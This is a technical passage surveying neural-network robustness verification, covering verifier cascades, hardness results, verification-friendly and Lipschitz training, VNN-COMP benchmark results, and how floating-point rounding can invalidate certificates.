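A cascade can also consist entirely of incomplete verifiers. If verifier i takes Tᵢ per input on average, and the first i verifiers together certify a share rᵢ of the inputs, the average time per input is

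T₁ + (1 − r₁)T₂ + (1 − r₂)T₃ + …

Maleki and colleagues apply the linear-programming verifier first and the semidefinite one only to the images that remain. They also test two ways to speed up the semidefinite stage. One adds its constraints in steps and stops as soon as an image is certified, and the other also skips steps that seem to add little. All the methods in the table certified 88% of images on both networks:

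| Method | Minutes per image, network trained for semidefinite bounds | Minutes per image, network trained for linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite verifier alone | 329.0 | 329.0 |
| Cascade | 190.8 | 59.2 |
| Cascade with stepwise constraints | 134.2 | 41.7 |
| Cascade that also skips steps | 111.3 | 34.6 |

The largest time saving is 89.5%, mostly because the linear verifier certified 82% of the images on that network, leaving only 18% for the semidefinite stage. The cascade's times equal the share of images left over multiplied by the semidefinite stage's average time, to the last digit reported. They therefore appear to be calculated rather than measured, and the leftover images could well take longer than average.

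Adding constraints gradually seems to bring no benefit of its own. An intermediate version of the semidefinite verifier, which leaves out some constraints, also certified 88% of images on the network trained for semidefinite bounds. It took 152 minutes, compared with 231 for the stepwise method and 192 for the version that skips steps. By the formula, a cascade with this version would take about 88 minutes per image on that network.

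The starting point was also very slow. Even the fastest cascade takes more than half an hour per image for a network with one hidden layer, whereas β-CROWN averaged 21 seconds per image on a different MNIST network with the ℓ∞ norm.

A cascade can certify more inputs than its strongest member. In one test by Maleki and colleagues, the semidefinite verifier alone certified 22% of images, and the cascade 36%. In theory the semidefinite verifier, which is tighter, should have been enough, but its solver failed to converge on some images that the linear verifier could handle.

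The formula also gives a rough estimate of the time needed to run FGP in ℓ∞ with ERAN as a fallback. On fmnist100x10, the median times were 0.021 seconds for FGP and 2.1 for ERAN, and FGP left 7% of images undecided. If we treat the medians as averages, the cascade would decide every image and take about 0.17 seconds per image, a twelfth of ERAN's time. The speedup would be smaller if the images that FGP can't decide are also hard for ERAN.

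### Why cascading classifiers is different

A cascade of checkers is sound if all the checkers examine the same network. Each tries to prove the same statement, that F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in the ball, and one valid proof is enough. The choice of checker doesn't affect the class the network assigns, so the cascade certifies every input that at least one checker can certify.

A cascade of classifiers can give false certificates even when each network in it has a sound verifier. The cascade tries its networks in a fixed order. For each input, it returns the answer of the first network that can be certified there and counts the input as certified. If no network can be certified, it returns the last network's answer without a certificate. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that this rule is unsound.

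A cascade of two classifiers on a line can issue a false certificate, as this example with ε = 1 shows. Network P classifies inputs below 0 as "cat" and all others as "dog", while network Q classifies every input as "cat". The cascade runs P first and uses Q if P is not robust at the input. At 0.5, P is not robust because the ball extends down to −0.5. Q is robust everywhere, so the cascade returns "cat" with a certificate. At 1.2, P returns "dog" throughout the ball, so the cascade returns "dog". The two inputs are only 0.7 apart, so the certificate at 0.5 is false. Q's verifier correctly proved that Q's output doesn't change within the ball, but not that the cascade would keep using Q.

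Mangal and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this switching and tested it on published cascades of two to seven convolutional networks. For MNIST in ℓ∞ with ε = 0.1, one cascade appeared to have a VRA of 96.3%. The attack found adversarial examples for 89% of the inputs that the cascade had certified and classified correctly, and only 11.2% of the test set was both classified correctly and able to withstand the attack. The best single network in that cascade had a valid VRA of 95.5%. For CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, the attack succeeded on only about 3% of the certified, correctly classified inputs.

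Mangal and colleagues write that, under attack, the cascades were almost always less robust than their best single network. Their table supports this for only 7 of the 15 cascades, all on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, every cascade's accuracy under attack was higher than the VRA of its best network. This doesn't show that the CIFAR-10 cascades are more robust, since a stronger attack might lower their accuracy further, and no one has a valid certificate for them.

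They also give a sound way to combine classifiers by voting. Inside the ball, only the networks without a certificate can change their answers, and in the worst case they all switch to the strongest rival class. The ensemble therefore issues a certificate only if the certified votes for its answer outnumber all the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one rival. Suppose three networks are each correct and certified on 50 of 100 inputs, with exactly two of them covering each of 75 inputs. The ensemble then has a VRA of 75%, compared with 50% for each network alone. Mangal and colleagues found such gains hard to achieve on realistic datasets, because the networks have to differ enough to cover new inputs but still overlap enough to win the vote.

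## Whether the cost stays manageable as networks grow

FGP took a median of 6.7 seconds per image on a network with 120 hidden neurons, but 0.057 seconds on one with 2,000. Fromherz and colleagues had trained the larger network in a way that moves the neurons' hyperplanes away from the images. A network's size affects running time mainly through the number of neurons that can switch inside the ball, for solvers and branch and bound as well as FGP.

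### What drives the cost

Lim and colleagues show that the computation needed for a region-by-region search is at most proportional to the number of activation regions multiplied by the computation needed to solve one convex program. FGP checks each region with much less computation, but it still has to visit every region that the ball touches, along with some that the ball misses.

The cost of branch and bound and mixed-integer programming depends on the number of unstable neurons. In the first layer, this equals the number of hyperplanes within ε of x, because the bounds there can be exact. In deeper layers the two counts differ, because a neuron with loose bounds can be counted as unstable even if it never switches, while FGP recomputes each hyperplane for every activation pattern.

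Branching on u unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᵘ cases, although one positive bound can settle many of them at once, a shortcut that FGP lacks.

The competition benchmark Relusplitter, which Ladner and colleagues describe, isolates the effect of unstable neurons. It makes stable neurons unstable without changing the function the network computes, and this makes the network harder to verify. FGP would probably slow down too, because more hyperplanes would cross the ball.

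Speed also depends on how the neurons are arranged. FGP was nearly 40 times as fast on six layers of 20 neurons as on the 120-neuron network above, which has three layers of 40. In ℓ∞, Fromherz and colleagues found that FGP performed better on deep networks and ERAN on wide ones. On nine layers of 20, FGP took 0.021 seconds and ERAN took 0.080, but on three layers of 40, FGP took 0.094 seconds and ERAN took 0.040. This is probably because ERAN relies on bounds that loosen with every layer, whereas FGP doesn't use such bounds.

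### Hardness in each norm

Katz and colleagues' hardness proof covers linear conditions on the input, which include the ℓ∞ ball, and Weng and colleagues' hardness result covers approximating the ℓ1 radius. Neither covers ℓ2, although Lim and colleagues cite Weng and colleagues' result for ℓp norms in general. A short construction shows that the yes-or-no question is also hard in ℓ2.

It starts from satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem. The task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause, such as "a or not b or c", is true. Give the network one input per variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true, and define the margin as the sum of these terms, minus 0.1:

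- for each clause, ReLU(1 − the sum of its three literals), where "not b" counts as 1 − b;
- for each variable, ReLU(xᵢ) − 2·ReLU(xᵢ − 0.5).

At a corner of the unit cube, a clause's term is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. A variable's term is 0 when the variable is 0 or 1, and positive in between. If the formula has a solution, the margin at the corner for that solution is −0.1.

If the formula has no solution, the margin is positive throughout the cube. A margin of zero or less would require every input to be within 0.1 of 0 or 1. Rounding the inputs would then give an assignment that makes some clause false, and that clause's term alone would be at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, which would make the margin positive. The network is therefore robust at the centre of the cube, with ℓ∞ radius 0.5, exactly when the formula has no solution.

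The argument extends to ℓ2 by adding a first layer that clips each input to the range from 0 to 1, using ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(xᵢ − 1). The verifier then checks the ball of radius 0.5√n around the centre of the cube [0, 1]ⁿ, where n is the number of variables. This ball contains the cube, and clipping moves every other point of the ball into the cube, so the answer is the same as for the cube alone. A fast complete verifier for ℓ2 would therefore solve satisfiability quickly too.

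This is a worst-case result, and random formulas of moderate size are manageable. The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks built in much the same way from random formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Four of the thirteen tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds.

### How many regions there are

According to Lim and colleagues, Serra and colleagues (2018) give the tightest known upper and lower bounds on the maximum number of activation regions, and both grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Hanin and Rolnick's upper bound on the expected number is exponential in the number of neurons or the number of inputs, whichever is smaller.

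The number of regions inside a ball can grow exponentially with the number of hyperplanes that cross it. Suppose k first-layer hyperplanes pass through one point inside the ball and their normals are linearly independent, which requires at least k input dimensions. Near that point, a small step can make each pre-activation positive or negative independently of the others, so all 2ᵏ on-off combinations occur inside the ball. Two such lines cut a disc into 4 regions, three such planes cut a ball into 8, and 20 such hyperplanes make 1,048,576 regions.

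In the earlier example of 20 perpendicular hyperplanes, each was 0.48ε from x, and the ball touched only 6,196 regions because the hyperplanes met outside it. If each is closer than ε/√20, or about 0.22ε, they all meet inside the ball. GeoCert then can't use exact distances to rule out any regions, so it too has to visit over a million. Faster hardware helps only a little, since a machine a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more hyperplanes.

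Hanin and Rolnick's bound helps little for images. The adversarially trained MNIST networks on which Fromherz and colleagues tested FGP have 784 inputs and at most 180 neurons, so the smaller number is the number of neurons. Networks with few inputs can have far fewer regions than on-off patterns. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and 300 neurons. If all 300 were in one layer, they would form at most about 2 × 10¹⁰ regions, compared with 2 × 10⁹⁰ on-off patterns. A verifier can also split a low-dimensional input space directly rather than the neurons. One 2026 competition benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved all 32 of its instances.

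### Training networks to be easy to verify

Ordinary adversarial training is meant to move the decision boundary away from the training images, but it does not address the neurons' hyperplanes, which also slow FGP down. Fromherz and colleagues therefore tested FGP on networks trained with two methods that do address them.

Maximum margin regularization (MMR), from Croce and colleagues, adds a penalty for each hyperplane near a training image. A hyperplane at distance d contributes max(0, 1 − d/γ), which falls to zero at d = γ. Fromherz and colleagues set γ to 2.5 for both neurons and decision boundaries, and applied the penalty to the 100 nearest neuron hyperplanes and all nine decision boundaries. FGP computes these same distances, so the training directly reduces the number of hyperplanes that FGP will find within ε.

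ReLU stability training (RS), from Xiao and colleagues (2019), adds −tanh(1 + l·u) to the training loss for each neuron, where l and u are the lower and upper bounds on its pre-activation. The product l·u is negative only when the neuron is unstable, so the penalty pushes both bounds to the same side of zero. Fromherz and colleagues combined RS with adversarial training and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

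The table gives FGP's results in ℓ2 on 100 images per network. The Fashion-MNIST networks used MMR and ε = 0.25, and the CIFAR-10 network used RS and ε = 0.1:

| Network | Median time (s) | Robust | Not robust | Unknown | Timed out | VRA | Highest possible VRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fmnist200x4 | 0.025 | 81 | 14 | 4 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| fmnist200x6 | 0.087 | 66 | 12 | 3 | 19 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
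| fmnist100x20 | 0.057 | 86 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.058 | 86 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

FGP never timed out on the network with 20 layers of 100 neurons. It timed out on 19 images with the network that has six layers of 200, even though that network has fewer neurons in total, which again suggests that width is harder for FGP than depth.

GeoCert also gained from MMR training, though less than FGP. It decided 59, 33 and 50 images on three Fashion-MNIST networks and didn't support the fourth network, which was convolutional. The mixed-integer solver decided no images on any of the four. In ℓ∞, ERAN benefited less from MMR than the two geometric methods. On a Fashion-MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons, ERAN took 0.98 seconds, GeoCert 0.75 and FGP 0.012.

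### What verifiability costs in accuracy

FGP decided all 100 images, so a better verifier could not have raised the CIFAR-10 network's VRA above 0.27. The VRA is low because the network misclassified most of the robust images. Even if it classified all 14 non-robust images correctly, its accuracy on this sample would be only 41%. Strong regularization can make a network robust by making it less responsive to its input in general, including to the features that distinguish a cat from a truck.

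Later training methods have eased the trade-off but not removed it. De Palma describes losses that combine adversarial examples with interval bounds and can be tuned anywhere between the two. These losses give the best certified networks in ℓ∞, but those networks still have much lower ordinary accuracy than adversarially trained ones. De Palma narrows the gap by also training the certified network to match the internal features of an adversarially trained one.

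Verification time is a problem even for networks trained this way. For a new competition benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with one of these combined losses and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results, which for CIFAR-10 were:

| ℓ∞ radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
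|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At the smaller radius, the wide network was more accurate but had a lower certified accuracy. If all the timed-out images were robust, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the other network. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but the verifier could not prove it in time. At the larger radius, width made little difference to the number of timeouts. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 runs timed out, and those runs took about 35 days of computing.

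### Building the certificate into the network

Two of FGP's authors, Klas Leino and Matt Fredrikson, soon took a different approach. With Zifan Wang, they introduced GloRo Nets in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), which need no search after training. The network comes with an upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant of its whole vector of scores. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting certificate. In ℓ2, the prediction cannot change within a distance of

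(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2·L).

The factor √2 appears because the top score can fall while another class's score rises. If L = 1 and the two highest scores are 3.1 and 2.4, the certified radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. Certifying each input requires only the forward pass that classifies it, however many neurons could switch within the ball.

The same formula is nearly useless on an ordinary network. The simplest bound on L is the product of the layers' constants, where a linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. This bound is tight only if the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. That is usually far from true, and the error multiplies with depth. A GloRo Net therefore includes the bound in its training. It has an extra output class, "not certified", which gets the highest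 score whenever the margin is too small for the chosen ε. Avoiding that output requires the network to learn large margins and a small L together.

Later designs make the product itself tight. If every weight matrix is orthogonal, it preserves the length of every vector, so there is no stretching to overcount. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, keep the matrices orthogonal by moving them only along the set of orthogonal matrices during training. They also replace convolutions with simple shifts of the image's features, which preserve length too. The table compares their results with those of BRONet, a 2025 network by Lai and colleagues. All certified accuracies are for ℓ2:

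| Dataset and radius | Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
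| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt's 81.7% at radius 36/255 (about 0.14) is three times the VRA of 0.27 that FGP reached on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius of 0.1. The networks differ greatly in size and training, so this comparison is weak evidence about the verifiers, but anyone free to choose the network would choose the newer approach.

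On ImageNet, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a percentage point higher than that of a BRONet with less than a twentieth of the parameters, although the BRONet was also trained on generated images. Larger networks still help, and in a test on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, quadrupling the width of a 32-layer LipNeXt raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%.

LipNeXt may not be the best 2026 method on every measure, since *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) also reports state-of-the-art certified accuracy, for a Lipschitz network with random components. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes randomized smoothing as the other leading approach for ℓ2. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote,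 and its guarantee holds only with high probability. Fromherz and colleagues needed 100,000 copies and about 4.5 seconds per image to match a published confidence level.

Lipschitz certificates don't help someone who already has a network and can't retrain it. They also don't produce counterexamples, so a small certified radius may mean that the input is fragile or that the bound is loose. A verifier can still help on Lipschitz-trained networks, where SDP-CROWN certified more images than the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants did. Transformers are harder to certify this way because their attention layers multiply the input by itself, so no single constant limits how fast the output can change. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

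### What verifiers can handle now

The annual VNN-COMP competition is the broadest test of verifiers on existing networks. Kaulen and colleagues report that eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew, and that the competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT, which adapts the conflict-learning methods of logic solvers, and PyRAT, which propagates sets of possible values through the network.

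The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. It combines bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor. PyRAT solved 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637.

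The 94% figure makes the problem look easier than it is, because 1,080 of the instances came from a single benchmark of small text classifiers, each with about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all of those and 91% of the rest. SuperSimple, an entry that runs an attack and then optimised linear bounds without branching, solved 46%, which gives a rough idea of how many instances are easy.

The results also confirm that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty:

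| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 88.5% |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% |

VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but it had only 18 instances, and some of them allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most neurons stable. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their instances unsolved. Their attention layers are harder to bound than ReLUs, and their benchmark excludes images that simple bounds can certify. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks use a similar filter. α,β-CROWN solved 63% of the instances on Kaulen's six networks, many of which were deliberately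 chosen to be slow.

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses an ℓ2 ball, though a few others have no description yet. The image benchmarks let each pixel vary within an interval, which is an ℓ∞ condition. The competition's new file format can express nonlinear conditions, so future benchmarks may be able to include ℓ2 problems.

No tool that searches by projection entered in either year, judging by the developers' descriptions. The most similar entrant is probably nnenum, which tracks the paths that a set of inputs can take through the ReLUs. It runs on a CPU and came eleventh in 2026. The developers of a tool like FGP would have little reason to enter now, because the competition uses the norm in which projection has the least advantage and includes many networks with layers that FGP does not support.

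## Whether a certificate holds for the program that runs

FGP's soundness proof and the guarantees of exact solvers treat every weight, distance and score as a real number. The programs use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits (about seven in single precision and sixteen in double), so they round after every operation. A certificate can therefore fail for two reasons. Rounding in the verifier can lead to a false conclusion about the network that the weights define. Rounding in the network when it runs also changes its scores slightly, so even a correct conclusion about the network that the weights define may not hold for the program that runs.

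### How rounding can hide a hyperplane

A computer that keeps only three significant digits illustrates the problem. For the input x = (1.11, 1.67) and the decision boundary 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 15, the left-hand side at x is 3.33 + 6.68 = 10.01. The true ℓ2 distance to the boundary is therefore 4.99/5 = 0.998, so the boundary enters the ball of radius ε = 0.999. The computer rounds 10.01 to 10.0 and gets a distance of 1. Because this is more than ε, FGP leaves the boundary out of its queue and can return "robust", although there are adversarial examples at distances between 0.998 and 0.999 from x.

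If the computed distance is too small instead, FGP only queues a hyperplane that it could have skipped, which can't produce a false certificate.

FGP rounds when it computes the gradient a, the intercept b and the dot product aᵀx, which has 784 terms for an MNIST image. It rounds again in the subtraction and division that give the distance it compares with ε. The subtraction can lose the most accuracy. If b and aᵀx are both near 1,000 and differ by 0.001, single precision leaves at best one or two correct digits in the difference.

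The theorem and proofs of Fromherz and colleagues do not account for any of this. *fast-geometric-projections*, the documentation of their published tool, lists options for the time limit, the batch size and the full-queue variant, but none for a tolerance or a rounding mode.

FGP's "not robust" answers are safer because FGP runs the network on the projection before returning them. But the projection lies exactly on the decision boundary, where two scores tie in theory and rounding determines which is higher. If the computed point falls just short of the boundary, the network still assigns it x's class, and FGP returns "unknown" for an input that is not robust. An implementation could count near-ties as adversarial, but some of its "not robust" answers might then be wrong.

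### Adversarial examples inside certified balls

For a linear classifier, the certified ℓ2 radius is the distance from x to a single hyperplane, the same formula FGP uses. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked radii computed this way. They moved from x straight towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tried many floating-point neighbours of that step. The attack found an adversarial example within the computed radius for more than 50% of inputs on random linear classifiers and up to 23% on a linear MNIST classifier. It also succeeded on up to 15% of inputs for an MNIST neural network with radii from a bound-propagation verifier. These rates use the step's length as computed in floating point to decide whether it is within the radius. When they required the true length to be within the radius, the rates were lower but still above zero.

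Many of these violations matter little in practice, because the step can be shorter than the certified radius by an amount that shows only in the 13th decimal place. They still disprove the certificate, because it covers every point in the ball.

Complete verifiers have the same weakness. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, in ℓ∞. They used ordinary robustly trained networks and chose only the images:

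1. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, so that a brightness change of less than one part in ten million would have lost the certificate.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the point in the ball where the margin was smallest.
3. They added random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel, staying inside the ball, until the running network gave a different class.

They repeated this for 32 images from each dataset and five implementations of the convolution layers, all from the PyTorch framework. The table gives the number of images for which they found an adversarial example that MIPVerify had ruled out:

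| Implementation | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Winograd convolution is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, and it accounts for 32 of the successes. All five programs implement the same network, so a certificate may hold for one and fail for another.

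The darkened images are extreme cases, so the success rate does not measure how often a certificate fails on an ordinary image. But the rate matters when an attacker can choose the input.

Loose bounds gave some accidental protection. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to certify an image so close to failure. FGP is probably more like MIPVerify in this respect, because when the nearest decision boundary determines the answer, FGP compares ε with the exact distance to that boundary, leaving no margin for error.

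Jia and Rinard could also defeat CROWN, but only with a network they designed themselves. Verifiers usually merge layers whose neurons are always on into a single layer, which produces different rounding errors from running the original layers in sequence. Jia and Rinard built a network whose output depended on that difference and found adversarial examples for all five implementations. FGP combines layers in a similar way whenever it computes a gradient for a fixed activation pattern, so the same design might work against it.

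### Networks built to mislead a verifier

An attacker who supplies the network can hide much larger failures. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network that triggers numerical errors in a verifier's mixed-integer solver. Szász and colleagues reran this attack on eight verifier set-ups. It succeeded against MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all use some form of optimisation. It failed against the other five, which included two configurations of β-CROWN.

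Szász and colleagues designed attacks that don't need the verifier to make a numerical error. They added a neuron to an MNIST network that computes a sum such as

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

The exact value of (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 1, and double precision gives 1. Single precision can't store 2²⁴ + 1, so it rounds this to 2²⁴ and gives 0. A network can compute this difference and use the result to switch its behavior. One such network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision.

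Other switches depend on the order of addition, which varies with the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together. In PyTorch on a graphics card, one network was 0.11% accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed them in batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues ran ten verifier set-ups on the first 100 MNIST test images for each network:

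| Switch | Set-ups that missed the hidden behaviour |
|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest to detect | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 10 of 10 |

Most of these failures don't contradict the verifiers' theorems. In nine of the ten precision tests, the network was robust in exact arithmetic but not in single precision, so a "robust" answer was correct for the real-number network. The exception was the test of β-CROWN in single precision, which used a network that was not robust in double precision or, because the exact sum is also 1, in exact arithmetic.

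The hardest switch never activated in the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, so that result shows a gap in the guarantee, not a working attack. The other switches activated in at least one environment. Someone who downloads a network from an untrusted source can't rely on a certificate that ignores how the network will run.

### Tests with known answers

Wrong answers are hard to spot on ordinary benchmarks because nobody knows the right answers. SoundnessBench can expose false certificates because it contains planted adversarial examples. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) tests for the opposite error with 225 problems constructed to be robust. One construction uses many pairs of ReLUs like the pair in the earlier one-input network. The difference between the two ReLUs in each pair is never negative,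 but loose bounds allow negative values.

| Verifier | Robust (correct) | Not robust (wrong) | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the eight wrong answers to numerical tolerances, for example when ε was 0.999 times the exact robustness radius. Some labels are more certain than others. A mixed-integer solver supplied the exact radius for 31 problems, and such solvers normally round too. For another 22 problems, which use polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues searched numerically for a decision boundary inside the ball and kept the problem if 50 attempts found none. The other 172 labels follow from mathematical arguments.

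A false "not robust" is usually easy to catch, since the user can run the network on the supposed counterexample. A false "robust" is more dangerous, and Troxell and colleagues found one when they separately tested problems that were not robust. The cause was a programming mistake unrelated to rounding. One verifier checked several ways the network could fail but returned only the last result, so it could return "robust" even if an earlier check had found a failure. The developers have since fixed it.

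### Safety margins

The easiest precaution is to verify a slightly larger ball than needed, for example ε = 0.1 to support a claim about 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this alone guarantees nothing, since the error can be much larger for some networks. Jin and colleagues likewise found that an attack could still succeed after they subtracted 0.1 from the computed radius.

A margin does work for FGP if someone can prove a bound on the error in its distances. If FGP starts from the right activation pattern and every distance it computes is within η of the true one, then any hyperplane whose true distance from x is at most ε − η has a computed distance of at most ε, so FGP queues it. The soundness proof therefore applies to the smaller ball, and a "robust" answer for ε is a valid certificate for ε − η. In the three-digit example, η is at least 0.002. Bounding the error is difficult because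 η depends on the weights and has to cover every pattern that FGP visits.

A second margin has to cover rounding in the running network. If rounding can change the difference between two scores by at most τ anywhere in the ball, FGP can look for points where that difference falls to τ instead of zero. This only changes the intercept of each decision boundary, so it adds almost no computation, but again someone has to prove that the bound τ holds for the program that will run.

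### Outward rounding and exact arithmetic

Outward rounding tracks the error automatically by keeping a lower and an upper limit for every number, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. In the three-digit example, 3x₁ + 4x₂ then lies between 10.0 and 10.1, so the distance to the boundary is at least 4.9/5 = 0.98. This lower limit is below ε = 0.999, so FGP would queue the boundary. Outward rounding takes at least twice as much arithmetic. The intervals also widen with each layer, so FGP would visit more regions and return "unknown" more often.

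Jin and colleagues propose this defence for certified radii, and some bound-based verifiers already use it. The bounds it computes reliably contain the exact result. According to Szász and colleagues, they also contain the running network's result if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of addition as the network. If the order is unknown or varies, the bounds are no longer guaranteed to contain the running network's result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

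Exact arithmetic removes the verifier's own error completely. Jia and Rinard doubt that exact mixed-integer solvers would be fast enough for neural networks, but FGP is unusually well suited to exact arithmetic. Stored weights are fractions, so the gradients and intercepts are fractions too. The ℓ2 distance involves a square root, but FGP can avoid it by checking

(b − aᵀx)² ≤ ε²·‖a‖²,

which needs only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The numbers do get long. A gradient through nine layers contains products of nine weights, and each product can need 216 binary digits, compared with 24 in single precision. Graphics cards have no fast built-in arithmetic for such numbers, so FGP would lose much of its speed.

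The result would still apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard know of no deep-learning library that offers this. They suggest restricting weights and neuron outputs to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large enough compared with the possible error, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error, so the verifier and the running network agree. This approach requires control over how the network is built and may affect its accuracy.

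### Proofs that a separate program checks

A verifier can also produce a proof for a simpler program to check. The user then has to trust only the checker, however complicated the verifier's search was.

Marabou can produce such proofs for "robust" answers. In Example A with an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1, an adversarial example would have to satisfy 1 + 0.5x₂ + y ≤ 0, where y is neuron 2's output, x₂ ≥ −1 and y ≥ 0. The proof consists of the multipliers 1, 0.5 and 1 for these three conditions. With them, the checker computes

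−(1 + 0.5x₂ + y) + 0.5(x₂ + 1) + y = −0.5.

If all three conditions held, no term on the left would be negative, so the total couldn't be −0.5. The check doesn't depend on how Marabou found the multipliers. If Marabou splits neurons into on and off cases, the proof is a tree with a set of multipliers for each final case.

Marabou's original checker, written in C++, uses floating-point arithmetic and can make rounding errors. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) wrote a new one in Imandra, a programming language with exact arithmetic and a built-in prover for theorems about programs. They compared the two checkers on 90 proofs about a network that steers a small robot. Both accepted every proof, but the original took about 0.05 seconds on average and the Imandra checker about 106 seconds. Desmartin and colleagues attribute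 much of the difference to data structures chosen to make the theorems easier to prove, so a faster version seems possible.

Desmartin and colleagues used Imandra to prove that the checker uses the multipliers validly, that the on and off cases of a split cover every possibility, and that Marabou's eight rules for tightening ReLU bounds are correct. They leave to future work the final theorem, that the complete checker never accepts a false proof. The checker starts from Marabou's equations, so it can't detect a mistake in translating the network into those equations, or a difference between the equations and the running network.

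### What an FGP certificate would contain

Fromherz and colleagues don't describe a certificate that another program could check, but their soundness proof suggests one. What follows is an analysis of that possibility, not a published design. The certificate would be the list of activation patterns that FGP visited, and the checker would confirm that:

- x's own pattern is in the list;
- under every listed pattern, every decision boundary is more than ε from x;
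- whenever a neuron's hyperplane is within ε under a listed pattern, the list also contains the pattern with that neuron flipped.

FGP could also include the distances, but the checker would have to recompute them anyway. The order of the list doesn't matter, so several machines could each check part of it.

Each pattern needs one bit per hidden neuron. For mnist20x9, which has 180 hidden neurons, a pattern takes about 23 bytes, or nearly 800 bytes if all 189 distances are stored with it in single precision. If 20 hyperplanes within ε led FGP to visit 1,048,576 patterns, the certificate would take about 24 megabytes without distances and 0.8 gigabytes with them. With 40 such hyperplanes, the patterns alone would take about 25 terabytes, but FGP would run out of time long before listing them all.

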